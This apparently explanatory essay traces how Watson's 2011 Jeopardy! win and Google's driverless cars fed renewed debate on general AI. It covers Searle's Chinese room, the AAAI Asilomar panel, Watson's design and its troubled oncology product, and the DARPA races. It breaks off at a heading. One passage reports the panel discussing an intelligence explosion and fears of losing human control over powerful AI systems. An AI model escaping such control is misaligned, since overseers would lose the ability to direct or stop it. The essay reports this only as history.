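# How Watson and Driverless Cars Revived the Debate on Strong AI in the 2010s

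## What narrow, general and strong AI meant before 2010

In the first half of the 2010s, researchers, journalists and governments returned to a subject that most of the artificial intelligence field had set aside for decades: whether machines might one day match people across all intellectual work, and what would follow if they did. People who describe this change often point to two events. In October 2010 Google announced that it had been testing cars driven by software in ordinary Californian traffic, with a person in the driver's seat ready to take over. In February 2011 Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, beat two past champions of the American television quiz Jeopardy!. Each system did one job and could not have done the other's. Whether the two events changed what people expected of AI or became convenient symbols of a change that had other causes depends on what people expected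 beforehand. It also depends on the meanings of narrow, general and strong AI, terms that writers have not always used in the same way.

### Breadth and minds

Narrow AI means a system that does one task or a small family of tasks and cannot move to unrelated ones. A chess program is narrow however well it plays, and so is a spam filter. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a system that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do. Both terms describe a system's breadth, not how it works inside or whether it is aware of anything. The border between them is vague because nobody has fixed how many tasks count as "most".

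The philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase "strong AI" in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) to separate two views of what computers offer to the study of the mind. On the weak view, a computer is a tool. A psychologist can write a theory of memory as a program, run it, and see whether it makes the mistakes people make. On the strong view, which was the original meaning of "strong AI", a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things. Searle had no objection to the weak view but thought the strong one was false.

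Searle argued by imagining himself in a locked room. He reads no Chinese, but he has batches of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English for matching some shapes with others. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes out characters that happen to be good answers. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese, so he concluded that running a program is not by itself enough for understanding. Many critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still not understand a word. Philosophers still disagree about whether that answer succeeds.

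Nothing in the argument turns on breadth. The programs that Searle had in view were narrow ones, chiefly the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale on answering questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man receives a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, such a program could work out that he had not eaten it. Some enthusiasts held that it therefore understood the story. If they were right, the program was strong AI in Searle's sense and still narrow AI, because stories were all it could handle. The reverse is just as easy to imagine. A machine that did every office job in a city, with no more understanding than the man in the room, would be general AI and would not be strong AI. (Searle himself applied the argument to Watson in 2011.)

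Popular writers later changed the phrase's meaning. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" to mean machine intelligence at or beyond the human level, a definition based on ability. In this popular sense, strong AI is the same as general AI, and this was the sense mostly at issue in the debate of the 2010s. Winning a quiz show or driving through traffic is at best evidence of what machines can do, and anyone who accepts Searle's argument will say that neither is evidence of a mind.

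### Why researchers stopped speaking of general AI

General AI was the field's first aim. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues sought funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, based on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Herbert Simon, who attended, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Early programs proved theorems and solved puzzles, but many worked by searching through possible steps. The number of possible steps grows so quickly as a problem gets larger that a method could solve a toy problem and fail completely on a real one.

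The mathematician James Lighthill pressed this point in a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, after which British support for AI shrank to a few universities. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, cut its own spending in the same decade. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge as rules, but fell again when these proved expensive to maintain and the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987. Researchers call these funding collapses AI winters. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017), a study of thirty years of New York Times articles, found that discussion of AI fell from about 1987, as the second winter began, and reached its lowest level in 1995.

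Narrow work survived because a researcher could measure progress on it and show a sponsor the result. Its most famous success came in 1997, when Deep Blue, an IBM computer with purpose-built chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game rematch. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second and scored them by rules that its engineers and their chess advisers had tuned by hand. According to a Times article of the day, pundits were already describing the rematch as "another milestone in the inexorable advance of artificial intelligence". No general system followed. Very little of Deep Blue was useful outside chess, and IBM retired the machine.

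Roboticists explained this with Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. It holds that things people find hard, such as chess, tend to be easy for computers, while things people do without thinking, such as walking or recognising a face, are very hard for them. Stilgoe, in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, puts driving in the second group, because it takes no genius and most adults can do it. A driverless car might therefore deserve more weight than a chess computer as a sign of progress, but the paradox gives no reason to think that the car's software could do anything except drive.

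### Interest returns before the demonstrations

A small group had returned to the field's original aim some years before Google's announcement. After a workshop in 2006, they organised the First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence at the University of Memphis on 1–3 March 2008. In the call for papers, which Williams (2007) circulated as *CFP: First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, the organisers wrote that the field had set out to build thinking machines, but the task had proved very difficult, and researchers had settled on specific tasks in narrow domains as steps along the way. *Artificial general intelligence, 2008*, the proceedings edited by Wang, Goertzel and Franklin (2008), defines the subject as the study and reproduction of intelligence as a whole, independent of any domain. Because this definition is based on a research aim rather than the usual level of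 performance, a project could count as AGI research even if it had achieved very little.

The meeting was small but not fringe, with 49 accepted papers and the cooperation of the field's main learned society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The organisers of the second conference, AGI-09, held in March 2009, capped attendance at 150. Mainstream opinion was more sceptical. In a poll at a 2006 anniversary meeting at Dartmouth, most participants said a full simulation of human intelligence was more than fifty years away or would never come.

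In 2008, AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its published charge covered the nature and timing of possible successes in AI, including the prospect of systems reaching or exceeding "human-level" abilities. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, nearly all of them established AI researchers. They included Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and Sebastian Thrun, who would lead Google's driverless car project.

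The members worked for several months by email and telephone, then met at the end of February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The site was chosen partly as a nod to the molecular biologists who had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, drew only a limited parallel. The biologists had paused their research because they faced a sudden new power, whereas AI had progressed gradually, at a pace its own scientists openly called somewhat disappointing.

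One subgroup considered public fears and hopes, including an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and the "singularity", Kurzweil's name for the upheaval he expects machine intelligence to bring. It also discussed the worry that people could lose the ability to direct or stop powerful AI systems. The panel was sceptical of all three, but its members wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study how likely one was. The subgroup recommended telling the public that radical outcomes were improbable.

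A second subgroup dealt with nearer problems, including privacy, the handover of control between machine and person, and criminal use of AI. Another covered law and ethics and asked who would be liable when an autonomous system caused unforeseen harm. The panel had already identified two problems, handover and liability, that driverless cars would soon raise in public.

Six of the panellists presented highlights at IJCAI, the field's main international conference, in Pasadena on 15 July 2009. Ten days later, The New York Times published *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), by the reporter John Markoff. It opened with a robot that could find electrical outlets to recharge itself, computer viruses that no one could stop, and Predator drones. Markoff described scientists, impressed and alarmed, debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control. The panel's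 charge did mention guidelines for research, but little of this alarm appears in the interim report that the two chairs issued in August. Part of the article's tone may have come from Horvitz, who told the paper that "technologists are replacing religion". Strudelkugel picked this out as the key quote in a post on the technology forum Slashdot, also titled *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*.

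The theorist Lance Fortnow, who knew several of the panellists, wrote on his blog, Computational Complexity, that the story read a bit like bad science fiction. In the same post, *The Singularity* (2009), he reported that one panellist, David McAllester, thought the singularity could come within a couple of decades and would certainly come eventually. So the panel's scepticism was a majority view. McAllester held his opinion more than a year before Google showed its cars.

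### Demonstrations and tests

Google's cars and Watson both reached the public through demonstrations, which showed the systems under conditions that their makers helped choose. A test, by contrast, is an attempt to find out where a system fails. The distinction owes most to the sociologist Harry Collins, who argued in *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity* (1988) that a real experiment is untidy. Its outcome is uncertain, and the specialists who run it argue over what it means. The public usually sees something closer to a performance, which the people in charge have rehearsed until it works, and comes away with a certainty that the specialists may not share.

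Collins's best-known case is a train crash. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board sent spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy flasks that the public did not trust. On 17 July 1984, on a disused stretch of line, the board ran a 239-ton train into a flask at 100 miles an hour in front of television cameras, and the flask held. The board's chairman, Walter Marshall, told the cameras that anyone still unconvinced would never be convinced by anything. Collins and Pinch (2002) open their account in *Crash!* with this remark. The archivist's description in the National Railway Museum's *Operation Smash Hit* shows that engineers had also dropped and crushed flasks in less dramatic trials. They could have learned from those trials how much a flask would withstand. The crash showed that one flask survived one collision, for which the board had chosen the train, the flask and the place. Greenpeace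 objected on these grounds.

Demonstrations can also go wrong. Collins and Pinch pair the train with a crash that the US Federal Aviation Administration staged later in 1984 to demonstrate anti-misting kerosene, a fuel meant to prevent fireballs. The remotely piloted airliner came down badly and burned on camera. Television viewers saw a clear failure, but specialists kept arguing about how well the fuel had worked. Whether a demonstration succeeds or fails, viewers cannot easily judge how much the conditions contributed to what they saw.

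Stilgoe applies the distinction to driverless cars. He counts the desert and city races that DARPA held between 2004 and 2007 as genuine public experiments, because the cars could fail in public and many did. In the company drives and videos that followed, the makers had much more control over what could go wrong. A quiz match is partly a test and partly a demonstration. An essay in *Tech | Demo* (Eckel, Ernst and Schröter, 2023), a journal issue on technology demonstrations, calls the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol a demonstration "wrapped as a competition", and the phrase fits Watson too. Watson's opponents were trying to win and the result was open, as in a test, but IBM had chosen the game and spent years preparing a machine for it.

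### What would count as proof

A demonstration can change expectations whether or not it is good evidence about the technology, so the claim that Watson and driverless cars revived the debate on general AI needs separate evidence. That evidence could come from the timing of the change, the reasons people gave for changing their minds, and a comparison with other possible causes.

The timing is evidence against the claim that Google and IBM revived the debate, because interest was already rising before October 2010. The AGI conferences and the AAAI panel came first, and Fast and Horvitz date the sharp rise in the Times's coverage of AI to late 2009. They call its cause unclear, but note that it followed both new success with neural networks, programs that learn from examples, and the front-page story about Asilomar. Horvitz chaired the panel, so he has an obvious stake in the second explanation.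 The demonstrations may still have sped up or widened a revival already under way. A visible jump in interest soon after February 2011 would support this weaker claim, while a smooth climb from 2009 would count against it.

People's stated reasons for changing their minds are better evidence when they gave them at the time. Many authors mention Watson or the Google car in an opening paragraph, but they may only have wanted an example their readers would recognise. Selman's testimony is more useful because he reports a change of mind among his colleagues. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, he recalls that its members saw no great urgency and found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. He says a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their views, and attributes this to a series of events, chiefly that machine perception had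 at last begun to work.

The comparison with other causes is the hardest of the three. Stilgoe notes that neural networks were improving quickly from about 2008, once researchers ran them on graphics chips. Kurzweil's book was widely read, and a film of it was on the way. Institutional work was also already under way. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces that long-running Stanford project back to the AAAI panel, which finished its meetings before either demonstration. The causes also overlap. A driverless car demonstrates machine perception because it has to see the road, so a researcher who credits perception may well have had the cars in mind.

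## IBM's Watson: the 2011 quiz win and its later use in medicine

Watson could neither see nor hear, so better machine perception cannot explain its win. IBM and the producers of Jeopardy! agreed to leave out clues that relied on pictures or sound, and the machine received the rest as text. The difficulty lay in the language of the clues, which are full of puns and roundabout descriptions and cover almost any subject. A contestant has about three seconds to come up with an exact answer.

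In Jeopardy!, three players face a board of 30 clues in six categories. After the host reads a clue aloud, the first player to press a buzzer may answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and lets the others try. A game has two such rounds. Three clues across the two rounds are hidden Daily Doubles, which only the player who picks them may answer, after placing a bet. The game ends with Final Jeopardy, a single clue that all the players must answer after betting in secret.

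The IBM researcher David Ferrucci led the project. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, 2010), a set of slides, lists "The Next Deep Blue" among the project's aims, along with uses that IBM's customers might pay for, including health care. The team began with PIQUANT, a question-answering program that four people at IBM had developed over six years. PIQUANT ranked among the best in the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations with simpler factual questions, but it got only 13% of 500 randomly chosen Jeopardy! clues right. Even on the 5% of clues where its confidence was highest, most of its answers were wrong. After months of trying to improve it with published methods, the team rebuilt nearly everything.

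### How Watson answered a clue

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), the team's technical paper, described the new design, called DeepQA, a few months before the match. DeepQA combines more than 100 techniques for analysing language, finding possible answers and assessing evidence, and learns from past questions how much weight to give each technique.

The team first loaded the machine with encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles, literary works and related passages from the web. It had no internet connection during play. One of the paper's examples of how the machine handled a clue uses "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974."

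Watson first analysed the clue. Programs parsed its grammar and looked for the word that showed what type of answer was wanted. Here the word was "he", so the answer should be a male person. Watson had to split some clues into parts. To name the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations, it had to identify the four countries and then find which was furthest north.

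Watson next generated candidate answers by extracting several hundred names and phrases from documents and passages returned by several search engines and databases. At this stage the team cared more about including the right answer than about excluding wrong ones, since no later step could recover an answer missing from the list. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for 85% of questions, which limited how many Watson could get right. A quick check then cut the list to about 100.

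For each remaining candidate answer, Watson searched again with the candidate added to the words of the clue, to find passages that might support it. One passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scoring programs then rated the evidence. A program that counted shared words gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score, because both names appear in the passage. Another compared grammatical structure, matched Nixon to the person who received the pardon, and gave Ford a lower score. Other programs checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, a date check ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, but not Cervantes.

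Finally, Watson merged candidates that meant the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined all the scores into one ranking with a confidence for each answer. The team used machine learning to set the weights, based on which scores had gone with right answers on thousands of old questions. It trained separate models for different kinds of clue. On the question of which country shares Chile's longest land border, simple search favoured Bolivia because the two countries' border dispute is often in the news, but evidence on geography and from more reliable sources put Argentina first.

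Watson took two hours to process each clue on a single processor. IBM's team spread the work over about 2,500 processor cores and cut the time to between three and five seconds.

### Precision against the share of clues answered

A contestant does not have to answer every clue, so the percentage of all clues that a system gets right is a poor measure of how well it would play. Ferrucci and colleagues instead plotted a system's precision, the percentage of its answers that are right, against the percentage of clues it chooses to answer. The system answers when its confidence passes a threshold, so lowering the threshold makes it answer more clues, usually with lower precision.

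The shape of the curve shows how good the confidence estimates are. A system might get 40 of every 100 clues right if it answered them all. With perfect confidence estimates, it could answer only the 50 clues it rated highest and still get 40 right, for a precision of 80%. If its confidence were unrelated to whether its answers were right, its precision would stay around 40% however few clues it answered.

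For comparison, the team analysed nearly 2,000 past games and plotted each winner on the same chart, forming what they called the winners' cloud. At its centre, winners answered 40% to 50% of the clues with 85% to 95% precision. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, averaged 62% of the clues at 92% precision. By the end of 2008, Watson had about 70% precision when it answered 70% of clues. By the 2010 paper, its precision at that level had risen to about 85%, which put its curve inside the cloud.

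The comparison slightly favors Watson, because a winner's 45% counts only the clues on which that player beat two rivals to the buzzer, while Watson's 70% comes from a test set with no competitors. Watson's curve showed that it would be about as reliable as a champion when answering the share of clues a champion usually gets, but not that it would win more clues than a champion.

### When to buzz

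The confidence figure mattered because a wrong answer costs money. Suppose a clue is worth *V* dollars and the player's answer is right with probability *p*. Buzzing gains *V* with probability *p* and loses *V* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected change in score is

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*V* = *V*(2*p* − 1).

Answering a $1,000 clue with 70% confidence gains $400 on average, while answering with 40% confidence loses $200. The break-even point is 50% confidence, which was roughly Watson's default threshold for answering.

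The calculation leaves out the opponents. A player who stays silent gains and loses nothing, but gives the others a free chance to score. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, therefore worked in chances of winning the game instead of dollars. Let *G* be what a right answer adds to those chances, and *N* the change from staying silent, which is negative. A wrong answer costs *G* and then roughly *N* again, because the opponents get their try. Buzzing is worth it when

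*pG* + (1 − *p*)(*N* − *G*) ≥ *N*, that is, when *p* ≥ *G* / (2*G* − *N*).

For a $1,000 clue early in a game between average contestants, the team's simulations gave *G* as about 3.25 percentage points and *N* as about −0.86. The resulting threshold is 0.44, so a player should sometimes buzz when the answer is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Former contestants who practised against Watson thought even 50% was too low, and some objected loudly, but the team kept Watson's threshold at 50%. Watson tended to be a little overconfident in that range, and its wrong answers often revealed the right one to the next player.

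Near the end of a game, the scores can move the threshold much further. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000 and its nearest opponent $13,500, with one $800 clue left before Final Jeopardy. A right answer would put Watson beyond reach, with more than double the opponent's score. Whether Watson answered wrongly or stayed silent, the opponent would have to answer the clue correctly to stay in the game. Buzzing therefore carried no risk, and the right threshold was zero. Watson should be more cautious when it is just ahead of an opponent. In an example with a last clue worth $2,000, the threshold jumps from 0.12 to 0.65 as Watson's score passes that of the leading human.

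Watson used similar calculations to place its bets and to choose squares, where the main aim was to find the Daily Doubles first. In the team's simulations, Watson won about 50% of its games against strong players when it used simple rules of thumb, and about 70% when it used the full set of strategies, so a good part of its winning margin came from strategy rather than language skill.

### The match of February 2011

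Watson played more than 100 practice games before it appeared on television. Between October 2009 and March 2010 it won 47 of 73 against ordinary former contestants. That autumn an improved version won 39 of 55 against semi-finalists and finalists from the show's Tournament of Champions. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned in their paper that one or two games could not give a statistically meaningful measure of how well the system answered questions. The practice record is therefore much better evidence of Watson's strength than the televised match.

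The opponents in that match were Jennings and Brad Rutter, arguably the two best players in the show's history. They played two games against Watson at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 14 January 2011, and the programmes were broadcast a month later. Ferrucci (2013) recalls sitting in an audience of company executives, major clients and his own team. An outside party had picked the clues at random from shows that had never aired, because IBM feared that writers who had Watson in mind would target its weaknesses.

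After the first game Watson had $35,734, Rutter $10,400 and Jennings $4,800. The final totals were $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. Watson's lead before the last Final Jeopardy was so large that no bet by Jennings or Rutter could have changed the winner.

Two of Watson's advantages had little to do with knowledge. It received each clue as a text file, so it never had to read a screen or follow a voice. It could also buzz faster. A light told the human players when they could buzz, and people take some tenths of a second to react to a light. Watson got an electronic signal and could press the button in about eight milliseconds, using a mechanical finger that the show had insisted on. The humans could beat it to the buzzer only by guessing when the light would come on. Jennings thought this mattered a great deal, and he had a point, because when all three players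 have the same answer, the fastest gets the money. Speed cannot explain why Watson's answers were right, though. Watson was also at a disadvantage because it could not hear the other players. After Jennings wrongly answered "the '20s" to one clue, Watson gave the same answer.

Watson made its best-remembered mistake in Final Jeopardy of the first game. The category was U.S. Cities, and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named for a battle in that war. Jennings and Rutter both wrote Chicago. Watson answered Toronto, followed by five question marks to show low confidence.

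Watson had 14% confidence in its answer, Toronto, and 11% in its second choice, Chicago. On an ordinary clue it would have stayed silent, but Final Jeopardy requires an answer. Watson bet only $947. Players bet before they see the clue, so the small wager can only have reflected the scores and Watson's estimate of how it would do in the category, not doubts about its answer.

A person who has heard of both cities would rule out Toronto at once, but Watson had no rule that firm. Category titles in Jeopardy! are often jokes (the paper mentions "tutu much", for clues about ballet), so the team had built the system to treat a title as a hint. Ferrucci pointed out that the words "U.S. city" did not appear in the clue itself, that several American towns are called Toronto, and that the Canadian one has a baseball team in the American League. Chris Welty, also on the team, suspected that Watson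 had failed to recognize that "its second largest" still referred to airports. The confidence estimate correctly flagged the answer as bad. But the error also showed how little Watson could draw on beyond associations in text, and critics who denied that it understood anything emphasized such errors.

### What IBM promised in medicine

IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* reports that IBM offered Watson for medical uses shortly after the quiz win, and that the technology press looked forward to a "Dr. Watson". In February 2013 IBM announced the first commercial application, a tool for judging whether proposed lung cancer treatments were appropriate. Its partners were the insurer WellPoint and Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York. A year later the company set up a Watson division with a billion-dollar investment. IBM's chief executive, Virginia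 Rometty, wanted Watson to earn $10 billion a year within a decade.

Watson for Oncology was the product that went furthest. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the software listed treatments in green (recommended), orange (for consideration) or red (not recommended). One IBM sales representative spoke of finding "even new approaches" to cancer care. According to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), IBM said the system covered 13 cancers, was used by 230 hospitals, and based its advice on data from real patients.

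Reporters from the medical news site STAT compared such claims with what they found in hospitals on several continents. Their 2017 investigation, which Scientific American also published as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering determined the recommendations. At one training session on bladder cancer, three specialists met with five IBM engineers and decided which treatments to mark green as recommended for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, a situation for which there was little good evidence. The software learned these doctors' preferences rather than which patients had lived longer.

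On Jeopardy!, Watson ranked its answers by the evidence it found, but in Watson for Oncology the search only supplied journal articles to accompany recommendations already settled by doctors at the New York hospital that trained the system. Some customers did not realise this. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida described the system to patients as "a worldwide consultation". Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's health division, told STAT that the amount of data removed any bias from the New York training. IBM later said that DiSanzo had been speaking of Watson in general.

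### What hospitals and researchers found

The earliest large failure was at the University of Texas's MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which was working with IBM to build its own Oncology Expert Advisor. According to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017), the system was meant to read the records of lung cancer and leukaemia patients, advise on their care and match them to clinical trials. MD Anderson shelved it after more than three years. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reports that auditors found the hospital had spent $62.1 million and skirted the university's purchasing rules. Those findings concern management and are weak evidence about how well the software worked.

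The project's leader, Lynda Chin, gave STAT more telling reasons. Medical records are full of abbreviations, errors and personal shorthand, and teaching a machine to read them proved much harder than expected. There was also too little data. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients at one hospital could be too few for researchers to find small groups that respond to a drug in the same way.

MIT Technology Review defended the technology, arguing that most of the criticism was a reaction to IBM's overoptimistic claims and that the shortage of medical data held back everyone in the field. This defense is partly fair, but IBM had made those claims itself and was charging hospitals between $200 and $1,000 per patient.

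A second STAT report, in July 2018, drew on IBM's internal documents. KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* describes them as slides that the health division's deputy chief health officer had presented the previous summer. They listed "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" made while IBM was promoting the product around the world. HealthExec dates the incidents to 2016 and reports that the documents blamed them on IBM and the New York doctors training the software on hypothetical cases, although IBM had told customers that it was based on real patients' data. IBM replied that the report was an out-of-date snapshot.

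Morris (2018) notes in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* that the advice harmed no patients. The phrase "multiple examples" also doesn't show how often the software went wrong. The criticism should still be taken seriously because it came from inside the company and from paying customers. One doctor at Jupiter told IBM, "We bought it for marketing," according to documents quoted by The Daily Beast.

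Most studies of Watson for Oncology measured how often its advice matched the decisions of a hospital's own panel of surgeons, oncologists and other specialists. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine such studies from China, India and South Korea, with 2,463 patients. The panel's choice was among the options marked green (recommended) or orange (for consideration) in 81.5% of cases, and among the green options alone in 52.7%. In the studies with full figures, the panel chose a treatment marked red (not recommended) for about one patient in ten.

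Watson's rate of agreement with doctors varied widely between hospitals. An unpublished Danish study found agreement of about 33%, and the hospital decided not to buy the software. For bowel cancer alone, *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% agreement on 250 cases at a Shanghai hospital, while *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* found 66.9% on 175. Local circumstances explain part of this variation. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites Thai work in which differences often came from regional treatment guidelines, and a Chinese review in which the main reason for disagreement was money. Since the software reproduced the preferences of one New York hospital, a low figure may mean only that another hospital treats its patients differently.

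Agreement with doctors is a weak measure of Watson's value, because a system that always matched the panel would have given it no new information. At Jupiter, STAT's reporters watched the software recommend a chemotherapy that the doctors had already picked for a 73-year-old with lung cancer. A second opinion should be most useful in hard cases, but agreement was often lower there. Zhou and colleagues found 91% agreement for earlier-stage bowel cancer and 75% once it had spread.

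In 2017 STAT found that nobody had published an independent study of whether the product helped patients, and that customers or IBM staff had taken part in nearly all the studies of how often it agreed with doctors. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme et al., 2021), a later study at a Bangkok hospital, also had IBM employees as co-authors. Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, responded to calls for trials by asking whether anyone had run a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison works only where the benefit is obvious, and the benefit of software that often repeated the doctor's own plan was not obvious. Doctors in India and Southeast Asia told STAT that the product saved them time and helped more patients get good care. This may well be true of hospitals with few specialists,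 but nobody had measured it.

In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell its health data business to the private equity firm Francisco Partners, and the business became Merative. Press reports put the price at about $1 billion, compared with the roughly $4 billion IBM had spent building the business.

### How far the win reached beyond the quiz

The match showed that a machine could answer factual questions, phrased in awkward English and on nearly any subject, as well as the best human players. This had seemed a long way off a few years earlier, when PIQUANT was getting 13% of clues right. IBM's team counted 2,500 different types of answer in a sample of 20,000 clues, and Watson could simply look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2% of clues.

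Jeopardy! clues covered many subjects, but the task stayed the same. Each clue had a short factual answer, and past shows supplied thousands of solved examples to learn from. The team had also begun testing whether the system could move to another task. In 2008 they ran the Jeopardy! version, unchanged, on the TREC questions, and it got about 35% right. Engineers then spent a few weeks adding components from older TREC systems and retraining the ranking, and accuracy passed 60%. When the team repeated the experiment in 2010, the system got 51% right before adaptation and 67% after, nearly matching its accuracy on Jeopardy!.

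Ferrucci and colleagues took this as a sign that DeepQA could be extended to other areas, and the evidence supports them for question answering. But people had adapted the system to the new task, which was another set of factual questions. A system that can be adapted this way still counts as narrow AI, though it handles a somewhat wider range of tasks.

Adapting Watson to cancer treatment took much longer. After nearly six years of work, the New York doctors and IBM's engineers had trained it in seven types of cancer. Much of the difference lies in the training material. A quiz clue has one right answer, which someone has written down, but nobody has a list of the treatments that would have served each past patient best, so the engineers used the judgement of one hospital's doctors instead. Any learning system of the time would have faced that obstacle, so Watson's record in medicine is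 a poor guide to the limits of AI in general, but a much better guide to what the quiz win implied about other work.

Most of that record became public only in 2017 and 2018. People who pointed to Watson in 2011 as a sign of what was coming could have read about the TREC experiment in *AI Magazine*, which had published the team's paper the previous autumn. But they had only IBM's plans to go on for Watson's use in hospitals.

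## Driverless cars: from the 2004 desert race to paid rides

Driverless cars failed publicly before they succeeded, unlike Watson, whose troubles in hospitals came years after its fame. On 13 March 2004 DARPA held a race for self-driving vehicles in the Mojave Desert. Congress had set a goal of making a third of the military's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, and research was moving slowly. DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle completed the 142-mile route from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, in the fastest time under ten hours.

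### The three DARPA contests

Of the 106 teams that applied, 15 qualified to start and two of those withdrew. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists what stopped each of the other 13. The best vehicle, Sandstorm, from a team at Carnegie Mellon University, went 7.4 miles before it veered off a mountain switchback and got stuck on an embankment. A rock the size of a football stopped another at mile 6. One vehicle tangled itself in wire, one flipped over at its first right-angle turn, and one circled the wrong way in the start area.

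Nobody won the prize in the 2004 desert race, but more than 330 journalists came, and within days DARPA had counted over 450 items about it on American television. The agency called the race a success, partly because it attracted people who had never worked on driverless vehicles. It doubled the prize and scheduled another race.

Twenty-three vehicles set out on a new 132-mile desert route in October 2005. Five finished, four of them within ten hours. Stanley, built by a Stanford University team under Sebastian Thrun, won in 6 hours 53 minutes, eleven minutes ahead of the first of two Carnegie Mellon vehicles. Thrun explained in *Toward Robotic Cars* (2010) that Stanley's lasers could detect obstacles only about 26 metres ahead, too close for fast driving, so the software also used a camera. It learned the colour and texture of ground that the lasers had found clear, then looked for similar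 ground much further away in the camera image. It relearned ten times a second as the terrain changed, which let Stanley drive at almost 40 miles an hour.

DARPA held its third contest, the Urban Challenge, on 3 November 2007 in a mock city at a former air force base in Victorville, California. The vehicles had to merge, pass, park and cross intersections among other traffic. Of the 89 teams that applied, 11 reached the final and six finished. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won, and Stanford's Junior came second.

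The course was still much easier than a real city. *Towards Fully Autonomous Driving* (Levinson, Askeland and colleagues, 2011), a paper from Thrun's group, notes that it had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights and left out most of the traffic code. Speeds stayed under 35 miles an hour, and DARPA officials could pause a vehicle to prevent trouble. Even so, the contests changed expert opinion well before Google announced its driverless car project. Chris Urmson, a leader of the Boss team, told the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010) that the consensus among roboticists in 2003 had been that the first race was "too hard". In 2005, five vehicles completed the second race.

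### Google's announcement of October 2010

Google hired its car team largely from these contests. Thrun led the project and Urmson joined him. Eight of the team's roughly 15 members had past or present ties to Carnegie Mellon.

The company announced the work on 9 October 2010, the same day as a New York Times story by John Markoff, who had also reported on the Asilomar panel. Google (2010) wrote that its cars had driven more than 140,000 miles, including trips from its headquarters to Hollywood Boulevard, down San Francisco's steep, winding Lombard Street and around Lake Tahoe. It said it aimed to prevent accidents, free people's time and cut carbon emissions. The Associated Press article *Google tests cars that can steer without drivers* (2010) adds that a safety driver was always at the wheel.

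According to the Robotics Institute, Google's eight cars had driven a little over 1,000 miles with no human intervention and more than 140,000 miles with what Google called the slightest human help. The larger figure measures how far the cars travelled with a person ready to take over, but not how often the person did. Google also chose the roads and the days. By the standard set out earlier, this was a demonstration, although Google was using the same miles to find faults. *Look, No Hands* (Naone, 2011) reports that the company would not say what it was spending.

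### How the car drove

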